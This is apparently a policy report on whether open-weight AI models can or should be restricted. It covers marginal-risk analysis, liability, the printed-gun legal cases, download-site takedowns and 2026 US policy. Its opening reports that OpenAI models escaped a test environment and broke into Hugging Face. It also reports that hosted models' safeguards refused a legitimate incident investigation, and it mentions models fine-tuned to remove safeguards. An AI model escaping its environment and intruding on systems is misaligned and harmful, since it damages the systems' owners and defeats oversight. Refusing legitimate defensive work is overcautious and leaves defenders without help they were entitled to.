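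A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of open models a concrete example. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first asked hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

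Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. AI companies could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service, without publishing weights.

### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the files and altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because they think defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would leave everyone exposed when one failed, and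 that outside scrutiny can make models safer, as it has with open-source software.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Fireworks makes money by hosting them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones, and that OpenAI may want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a company's business model helps predict its position. The prediction is imperfect, since OpenAI and Google signed although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not.

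These interests are a reason to check the signatories' factual claims, though they don't make the signatories wrong. The letter offers little evidence for its most important claim, that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that he thought the opposite at least as likely. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model instead, whether open or closed. Anthropic has its own commercial interest, since free models compete with the ones it sells.

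### The marginal-risk test

An open model may be able to help with a crime that people could commit just as easily without it. The marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for it in 2024. They applied it to the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. Hackers, small groups or states might use an open model to search programs for weaknesses.
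2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that makers of closed models could reliably block it, because looking for flaws is ordinary security work.
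5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use AI to search more thoroughly, and they usually have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis depends on defenders having the best tools and investing in them, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, however, they found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not completed the analysis.

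The test requires people to say which harm they mean and what they are comparing it with, but its answers can go out of date quickly. In early 2024, step 4 turned up no successful attacks. By October 2026, an open model had produced the Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's test. Those attacks used flaws that Firefox's developers had already found, so they don't prove that criminals are using open models this way, but they do make the 2024 conclusion unsafe to rely on.

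If regulators compare each new open model only with the previous one, every release may look harmless, even though ten releases that each raised misuse by 5% would together raise it by 63%. If they wait for proof of added harm in the real world, the weights will already be public. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or capture unforeseen risks.

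### Duties for whoever controls each decision

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that people give the decision to publish too much weight. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, whose developers answer for fixing its security flaws but not for what someone publishes on a Drupal site. Buytaert would divide responsibility for an open model in a similar way:

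- Model developers would answer for testing and for the decision to release.
- Distributors would answer for showing where a file came from and checking that it is intact.
- Product builders would answer for which data and tools the model can reach, and which of its actions need a person's approval.
- Users would answer for deliberate misuse.

Governments already regulate drink-driving at several points. They license bars, test drivers and set safety standards for cars. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable if that customer later causes a crash.

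Buytaert would let a government block an open model's release only if it had clear evidence that two conditions were met. The model must make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce that danger instead of sending people to another country or download site. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but thought it "just a matter of time" before one did.

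The answer to the second question, about displacement, will usually be no while another developer offers a similar model, but it could be yes for a model well ahead of every other open one. A government also couldn't answer the first question without thorough testing before release, so the scheme still needs some control at that stage.

The layers work best against accidents and careless companies. A person who downloads a model, connects it to hacking tools and runs it at home is both the product builder and the user. That person can switch off any approval step, which leaves only the user's duty not to commit a crime. Kim (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Problem* that when someone uses a local model to plan a biological attack, there is typically no way to know.

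### Policing access to closed models

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that American policy keeps regulating the wrong thing. In July a White House adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Moonshot allegedly collected the answers from Anthropic's Fable through a platform designed to avoid detection, and used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Stout replies that the alleged offences were a failure to secure a hosted service and a breach of chip controls, and that publishing the weights caused neither.

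Stout would therefore put more responsibility on the companies that sell access to models. These companies see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. That may make them the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Anthropic had already reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

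Stout also doubts that bans on the files would work legally. Putting Moonshot on the US export blacklist wouldn't stop an American from downloading a public file, and the main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials. Rules about services and transactions are more likely to survive a court challenge.

This is a good answer to the complaint that Chinese companies copy American models, but a weaker answer to misuse, because someone running published weights at home sends no requests to any company. Better security at closed services could still help indirectly. If distillation is part of why open models follow closed ones so closely, preventing it would lengthen the lag by acting before open models are released.

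### What liability would cover

Users are the simplest to regulate, because fraud, computer intrusion and poisoning are crimes whatever tool the criminal used. Legislators can add offences for newer harms, such as making sexual images of someone without consent.

Companies that deploy a model in a product would be liable for the harm its defects cause. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that sells a product containing a defective model could owe an injured person compensation even without proof that the company was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would usually not cover a hobbyist who shares an altered model for free.

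A use-based rule for commercial distributors might hold a hosting company liable if it ignored clear signs that a customer was committing crimes, or if it promoted a model tailored to an illegal purpose. The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. Liability under that order would depend on where a model came from, whether or not anyone had misused it.

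Liability gives companies with assets and reputations a reason to take care, but, as Gomes notes, it doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Suppose someone with $50,000 to lose causes $10 million of damage and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected payment is $5,000, or 0.05% of the damage. Prison deters some people whom damages would not, but terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than governments do, and someone willing to die in an attack has little reason to fear a court. Punishment also comes after the harm, when a court can order a fraudster to repay the money but can't reverse a mass poisoning.

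### Using the delay to build defences

The argument for adaptation starts from the fact that any given ability gets cheaper over time. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) distinguishes between watching the frontier and restricting a fixed ability. A government can watch the frontier by monitoring the few organisations with enormous computers. But to stop everyone from getting a model that could help a novice attack the power grid, it has to monitor more people every year as such models become cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

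The cost of training AI models has fallen quickly so far. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Running costs have fallen even faster, with Gomes citing an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag in practical use may be longer.

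Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help power and water companies improve their security, build new AI abilities into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Toner also supports keeping new frontier models private for a time to lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to keep an ability from everyone indefinitely.

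Bernardi and colleagues sort defensive measures by when they act. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through international agreements to trace and prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attempt more likely to fail, perhaps by using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Backup power works whichever model the attacker used, whereas an attacker can get round controls on a particular model file by switching to another model.

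In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheaper training could remove. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that find software bugs. Attackers could download them freely, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking major websites offline. They also acknowledge that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has been slow to invest in protecting them.

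Much therefore depends on whether defenders can work faster than abilities spread. They have about four months if Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is right. A software company can write a fix within days, but a hospital may take months to install it, and the Firefox attacks exploited that kind of delay. The problem may be worse in biology, where Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known.

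Because of this, Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release as well as stronger defences. If a defence takes 12 months to build and the buffer lasts four months, people are exposed for eight months. Doubling the buffer to eight months would cut that to four months. For a defence that takes three years, the same four extra months would cut the exposure only from 32 months to 28.

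## Can a published file be kept out of reach? The record of printed-gun designs

American officials have been trying since 2013 to stop the spread of files for printing guns. Most of the legal fight has concerned one publisher, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that Cody Wilson co-founded as a law student.

### The 2013 takedown

Defense Distributed began posting gun files in 2012, free to anyone in the world, according to a later opinion of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. MakerBot, a company that made 3D printers and owned a popular site for sharing designs, removed gun files from the site after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, saying they broke its terms of use. Defense Distributed responded by opening its own library for the designs that MakerBot had removed.

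In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted the design for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, online. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days, AIwire (2013) reported. On 8 May the State Department asked Defense Distributed to take down the Liberator and nine other files. It relied on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export technical data about weapons. Foreigners can read the open internet, so the department treated posting a file there as a possible export.

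Wilson complied, but said that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. By then, the ABA Journal noted, people had already reposted the files abroad, and a large file-sharing service said it would ignore any government request. Even if the State Department had traced and erased 99.9% of the 100,000 downloads, about 100 copies would have remained.

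The letter did work on its recipient, Defense Distributed, which had a known American address. Breaking arms-export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department took nearly two years to answer the publisher's request for a ruling on whether its rules covered the files, and did so only after the publisher sued, according to the EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital-rights group that supported Defense Distributed in court. The department then required a licence for most of the files. The EFF objected that a publisher had no way to challenge such a decision before a judge.

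### The settlement and the later export rule

In its 2015 lawsuit, Defense Distributed asked for permission to post its files while the case continued. A trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016. According to Justia's summary of *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), Defense Distributed lost on requirements unrelated to the merits of its free-speech claim. The judges reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would only delay publication, but if they were wrongly allowed online, no later ruling could undo it. Advocates of withholding model weights reason in much the same way. The judges' argument was weak for the Liberator, which people could already find abroad, but stronger for the new designs Defense Distributed wanted to post.

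The government nevertheless settled in 2018, agreeing to let Defense Distributed release its files to Americans. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, reports that the Justice Department had advised settling because it expected to lose on First Amendment grounds, as a State Department spokesman later confirmed. A group of states sued to stop the release. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked it with a temporary order in late July and extended the block on 27 August. Vanian (2018) reports in *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren't Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules* that Lasnik thought posting the plans could cause "irreparable harms".

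In January 2020 the US government moved most non-military guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which generally has looser rules. Commerce does not normally control published information, but it made an exception for gun files. Posting one online can require an export licence if it describes a complete firearm, or the frame or receiver that US law treats as the gun, and is "ready for insertion" into a printer or machine tool. A court order kept printed-gun files under the State Department's stricter rules until an appeals court lifted it in 2021.

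The exception controls only exports, so a publisher that blocks foreign users can go on supplying Americans. It also depends on the file's format, and may not cover a design that someone still has to convert before printing.

### New Jersey's criminal law

New Jersey tried to stop domestic distribution, at least to its own residents. In July 2018 its attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter ordering it to stop publishing printable-gun files for use in the state. The attorney general argued that the files helped people make untraceable and illegal weapons, and that publishing them therefore broke state laws on negligence and public nuisance. Blackman and Flores (2026) write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the attorney general also urged the company's internet providers to drop it. They represent Defense Distributed, so this is one side's account.

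The letter led to the files being removed from the website by 31 July. Within days, the publisher began taking orders online and mailing the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards, a slower method that it used from August to November.

That November the state legislature made it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun or certain gun parts. It also made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make them, if the recipient is in New Jersey and is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law defines distribution to include giving away, displaying and offering a file, so a website that offers files for free counts. Josh C reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that a 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second. That normally means five to ten years in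 prison instead of three to five.

Under this law, a publisher has to establish only where a visitor is and whether the visitor has a licence, which is much easier than working out what the visitor intends. However, the law also blocks a curious engineer who has no licence and no wish to hurt anyone.

Defense Distributed had sued in Texas over the attorney general's letter, and the two sides spent years arguing over where the case should be heard. A Texas judge sent it to New Jersey, and the Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was wrong. The New Jersey court refused to send the case back, then dismissed it in 2023. Defense Distributed appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

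### Earlier rulings on code as speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that abridge "the freedom of speech". Code is a hard case because the same lines can explain an idea to a person and make a machine act. Courts distinguish between coverage and protection. The government needs a free-speech justification for a restriction only if the amendment covers what is being restricted. In that case, a court examines the government's reasons and may still uphold the restriction.

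Three appeals courts considered code between 1999 and 2001. In *Bernstein*, a professor challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit sided with him. It found that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The judges expressed no view on object code, the form that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

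In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger*, a case about another professor, who wanted to post encryption code he had written to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores. It thought that what the code does should matter only when a court weighs the restriction. It sent the case back for "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

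In *Corley*, the defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held in 2001 that both source and object code can be speech when they convey information to another programmer. But it upheld the ban on posting the program, because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock a disc and not to what a reader might learn from it.

### The Third Circuit's decision

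On 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges cannot assume it does. The amendment does not cover purely functional code, meaning code that makes a machine do something and has no expressive purpose, use or intent. A publisher seeking the amendment's protection must first show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

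The panel rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, reasoning that playing or writing music is always expressive, whereas some code only performs a task. It also said that an act does not become speech because someone could learn from it, and gave the example of robbing a bank to teach bank robbery. The judges added that laws against spreading ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because ransomware is code. They also cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts as technical products, even though charts convey information.

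To decide whether the amendment covers particular code, a court must now consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything.

The judges didn't explain how much weight each factor deserves. They also didn't apply the factors to any gun file, because Defense Distributed's complaint contained too little information. The publisher had listed file formats and described some items only as "files concerning" the Liberator or a rifle magazine. It hadn't explained which files the law restricted, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the law. Defense Distributed asserted that every file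 had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but the judges required supporting facts. The dismissal was final because the publisher had declined the trial court's offer of a chance to add the missing details.

The company's other claims failed too. It argued that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal law, since one programmer might manage to use a file that another could not. The judges replied that the law covers only certain digital models and instructions, and that a jury can decide whether a particular file can program a printer to make a gun. They also dismissed a claim based on the right to bear arms because nobody in the suit said the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

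The court did not decide whether New Jersey may ban a printable gun file whose publisher shows that it is expressive. The title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, therefore overstates the ruling. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities" and perceived gaps in the facts. The foundation, which sued alongside Defense Distributed, plays down an important requirement in the ruling that publishers in three states must now prove their code is expressive before a federal court will examine the government's reasons for restricting it.

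### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026, Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (No. 26-184). One of their two questions concerns the dispute over Texas and New Jersey. The other is whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates information, even without further proof that the code is expressive.

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit considered function too early. They note that threats and incitement can cause harm, yet courts first treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They want courts to follow the same order for code, as in *Junger*. They also warn that publishers of unfamiliar technology may need expert technical detail in their first court filing, before either side has gathered evidence. They add that none of the gun files makes anything automatically, because a person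 still needs software, equipment, materials and judgement.

The publisher has a good case that the Third Circuit disagrees with the Sixth Circuit, since the Third expressly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning. The conflict with the Second Circuit is less clear, because *Corley* treats code shared between programmers as speech but holds that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected. The publisher's refusal to add facts may also count against it, because the justices might prefer a case in which they know what the files contain. Its lawyers reply that more detail would not remove the disagreement over the rule.

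Blackman and Flores report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the new five-factor test two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief to a company that shares gun designs.

New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition, but the Supreme Court asked for a response on 24 September. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it shows some interest but doesn't mean the Court will take the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court's docket page listed no new date for the justices to consider the petition (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*).

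If the justices decline the case, the Third Circuit's rule will remain binding in its own region, and courts elsewhere may follow it. If they take the case and adopt *Junger*'s approach, a lower court would probably still have to decide whether New Jersey's reasons justify the law. The state could win at that stage, as the government did in *Corley*.

### What enforcement changed

Defense Distributed once offered printed-gun files to the whole world. It returned to online publication in 2020, but it now screens visitors and sends files by encrypted transfer. It turns away people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. Although the company has fought New Jersey in court for eight years, the threat of prosecution evidently affected its conduct.

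But the company can control only its own transfers, and a customer in another state can pass a file on. In its own complaint, the publisher puts downloads from its 2012–2013 and 2018 releases in the millions. That figure doesn't show how many different people downloaded a file or how many of them printed a gun. Police counts of recovered guns are a better guide to harm.

Other suppliers remain active. In February 2026 California sued a Florida company that it accuses of unlawfully sharing gun blueprints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The company sued in return, claiming a right to publish. Designers have produced newer printable guns, some of them semi-automatic, so erasing every copy of the Liberator would now achieve little.

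A publisher can obey the law while most misuse continues, as the measure from the start of the report helps to show. Suppose that half the people in New Jersey who would misuse a printed gun try to get a design from Defense Distributed, that its screening stops 90% of them, and that 80% of those it stops find a design elsewhere. The screening would prevent 9% of the misuse (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

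New Jersey's law has probably reduced casual access to the designs, particularly among people who would not break the law to keep looking, although the court record contains no measurement of this. The designs are still available. Some legislators have since turned to the printers, which are physical products.

### What the ruling could mean for model weights

The Third Circuit did not discuss AI models, so applying its test to published weights is an inference. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

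Weights would look mostly functional under several of the five factors. Nobody can read them as an explanation, and most people who download them want to run the model, so in these respects they resemble object code more than the source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. A developer could reply that researchers also study weights directly and publish them so others can check their results. A developer that supported this claim with evidence about real users would give a court the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out. Some open releases would then probably qualify for coverage, especially those that accompany research.

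A government would next have to justify the restriction, and a broad law on model weights would be harder to defend than New Jersey's law on gun files. A file that can program a printer to make a gun has a narrow use, while a capable general model can help with fraud but also with homework, medicine and software repair. A law banning any model that "may be used" for a crime would cover nearly all models and burden a great deal of lawful communication. A ban on distributing models altered for one illegal purpose would be easier to defend.

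Federal export law could in principle treat AI model weights as it treats gun files, as an exception to the usual freedom to publish. But when the Commerce Department wrote controls on AI weights in January 2025, it exempted published weights, and it abandoned the whole rule that May.

Even a law that survived in court would mainly affect publishers that American prosecutors can reach. Defense Distributed changed its website because it operates from Texas. Moonshot, in China, would have less to fear from a state attorney general's letter, though an American site that hosts its files would have much more reason to comply.

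## Could download sites hold back open model weights?

Most developers of open models publish the weights on Hugging Face, a company based in New York. In a spring 2026 review of its site, Hugging Face counted more than two million public models, and the 200 most popular accounted for about half of all downloads. This makes the company a strong candidate for a regulatory chokepoint. An order to Hugging Face could remove the files that account for much of the site's downloads, although it would not remove the copies people already have.

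### How the files travel

A developer uploads the weights as a set of large files, with a descriptive page called a model card. Users download the files through a browser or software that fetches a model by name. Automated systems may fetch the same files many times, so download counts overstate the number of users. Fedasiuk's *China’s AI is spreading fast. Here’s how to stop the security risks* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year and that Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives, but cautions that downloads don't necessarily lead to products.

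Alibaba runs a site similar to Hugging Face, called ModelScope, and many Chinese developers publish on both. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and users there have turned to ModelScope and to mirrors, which keep copies of Hugging Face's files on other servers. Chinese developers still became the leading publishers of open models.

Developers can also release weights without a download site. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model by posting a link to a BitTorrent download. With BitTorrent, each person who downloads a file passes pieces of it to others, so no central server holds a copy that a court could order removed. The leaked LLaMA weights also spread through BitTorrent.

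Some weights reach users inside other products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

### What the sites remove

Hugging Face's rules forbid malicious software and sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, among other things. The site can take down models that break these rules. It also lets developers gate a model, so users must log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before downloading it. The developer can approve applicants automatically or one at a time. But gating covers only the developer's own page. Meta gates its Llama models, but other users have posted ungated copies on the same site.

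Automated scanning works best on files that could attack the downloader's computer. War on the Rocks reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A scanner can look for instructions that a model file has no reason to contain, but it can't detect how someone will use the model. Even hidden behaviour that a hostile developer has trained into the weights is extremely hard to find.

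A takedown can also come too late. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. A more popular model, gpt-oss-120b, is downloaded 3 million times a month, or about 1,000 times every 15 minutes.

The best evidence on harmful files concerns deepfakes. In a 2025 study for the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for model variants made to depict a particular real person. Using the information posted with each file, such as its description and download count, they found almost 35,000 variants, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them, and many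 showed signs that the maker intended sexual images. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

The study counted files and downloads, not images, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed. The variants broke the sites' terms of service, so those rules had failed to keep such files off the sites.

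Under pressure from card companies, Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the Oxford count, but the ratio is rough because the two counts cover different dates and may define the models differently. The moved models probably made up a larger share of use, because people are more likely to save popular files. Even so, the ban seems to have made many of these models harder to find, at least for a time.

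Sites have done much less about text models altered to remove their safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories of such models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests, including some for criminal instructions and election disinformation. The altered models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so a site could disrupt much of the supply by acting against a small number of accounts, at least until their owners opened new ones.

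Hugging Face generally allows these models. Some users want them for fiction or security research, and the site's staff found in July 2026 that safeguards on hosted models could block legitimate work. A rule against every model that rarely refuses would therefore affect many harmless users. It would also be hard to write, because some developers release models with few safeguards to begin with.

### Recognising a renamed model

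To keep a file off its pages, a site has to recognise the file when someone uploads it again. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a site can block exact copies automatically. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, and fine-tuning or quantisation changes many weights.

Researchers have developed methods that tolerate more alteration:

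- Comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so an altered model stays much closer to its parent than to a model that someone trained separately. A site can make this comparison because it holds both files.
- Planting a fingerprint. The developer trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can test a suspect model, even one available only through a hosted service.
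- Watermarking the output. The developer trains the model to favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect but readers don't notice. Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing watermarks for open models in 2025 and found that they did not survive common changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging with another model.

Tse and colleagues conclude that people can defeat lineage tests and watermarks in the weights with some effort, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. They also point to work that maps public repositories in a searchable atlas, which could help a site find unlabelled models related to one it had removed.

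Distillation is harder to trace because it uses a model's answers rather than its weights, so comparing the two models' files may show nothing. Chae and colleagues found no standard way to disclose this kind of influence, and say that developers rarely disclose it.

A model's origin is also a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Most of Qwen's 200,000 derivatives are presumably used for ordinary work. Tracing is therefore more useful for enforcing rules about a model's national origin than rules about misuse, and the American government has mainly been considering rules about origin.

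### What Washington considered in 2026

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), officials soon distanced themselves from the Axios report and were also considering narrower measures.

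The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025. The administration then held off to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

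Americans could still download a listed company's published weights, as Stout points out, so ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) overstates the effect when it describes a listing as a way to block American access to a company's technology. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in. A listing could still slow a developer's work on its next model by making American chips and software harder to buy.

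Officials also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would target a real chokepoint, since the main hosts are easy to find and have money to lose. The effect would depend on what counts as hosting. A rule covering companies that store the files would make downloading less convenient, while one covering companies that run the models would affect people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

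Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the third possibility, sanctions on Chinese developers that had stolen from American ones. Sanctions can stop Americans from paying a company or signing contracts with it, but they would not remove a file that is free to download. Bessent also raised them as a response to intellectual property theft, not to crimes that people commit with the models.

By early December, the administration had apparently adopted none of these measures in response to Kimi K3. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirmed in mid-October that the feared listings had not happened. In November officials were discussing a milder idea, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as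 an attempt to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

### Why the enacted limits run through government purchasing

The limits Congress has enacted apply to the government's own systems and suppliers. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the Pentagon and some other agencies bar employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems.

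Sharma attributes this pattern to the possibility that a ban on downloads might not be legal. It would raise free-speech questions that are still unsettled in the printed-gun cases. A government has much more freedom as a customer, because it can refuse to buy a product without forbidding anyone else to use it.

Purchasing rules are also easier to enforce. A contractor has to answer the government's questions about its product and may lose the contract if it lies, so the government doesn't have to trace every file itself.

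Two proposals would extend these rules to software built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October 2026, would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. It would make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and would cover both their models and any substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

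These rules could influence companies well beyond the government. A software company may not want to maintain separate versions for federal customers and everyone else, so it may drop Chinese models altogether. Another article in Just Security suggests that testing standards could spread similarly. Cloud providers and large customers would adopt voluntary standards first, and federal contracts would later make them binding, as happened with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive government information.

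### The House committees' recommendations

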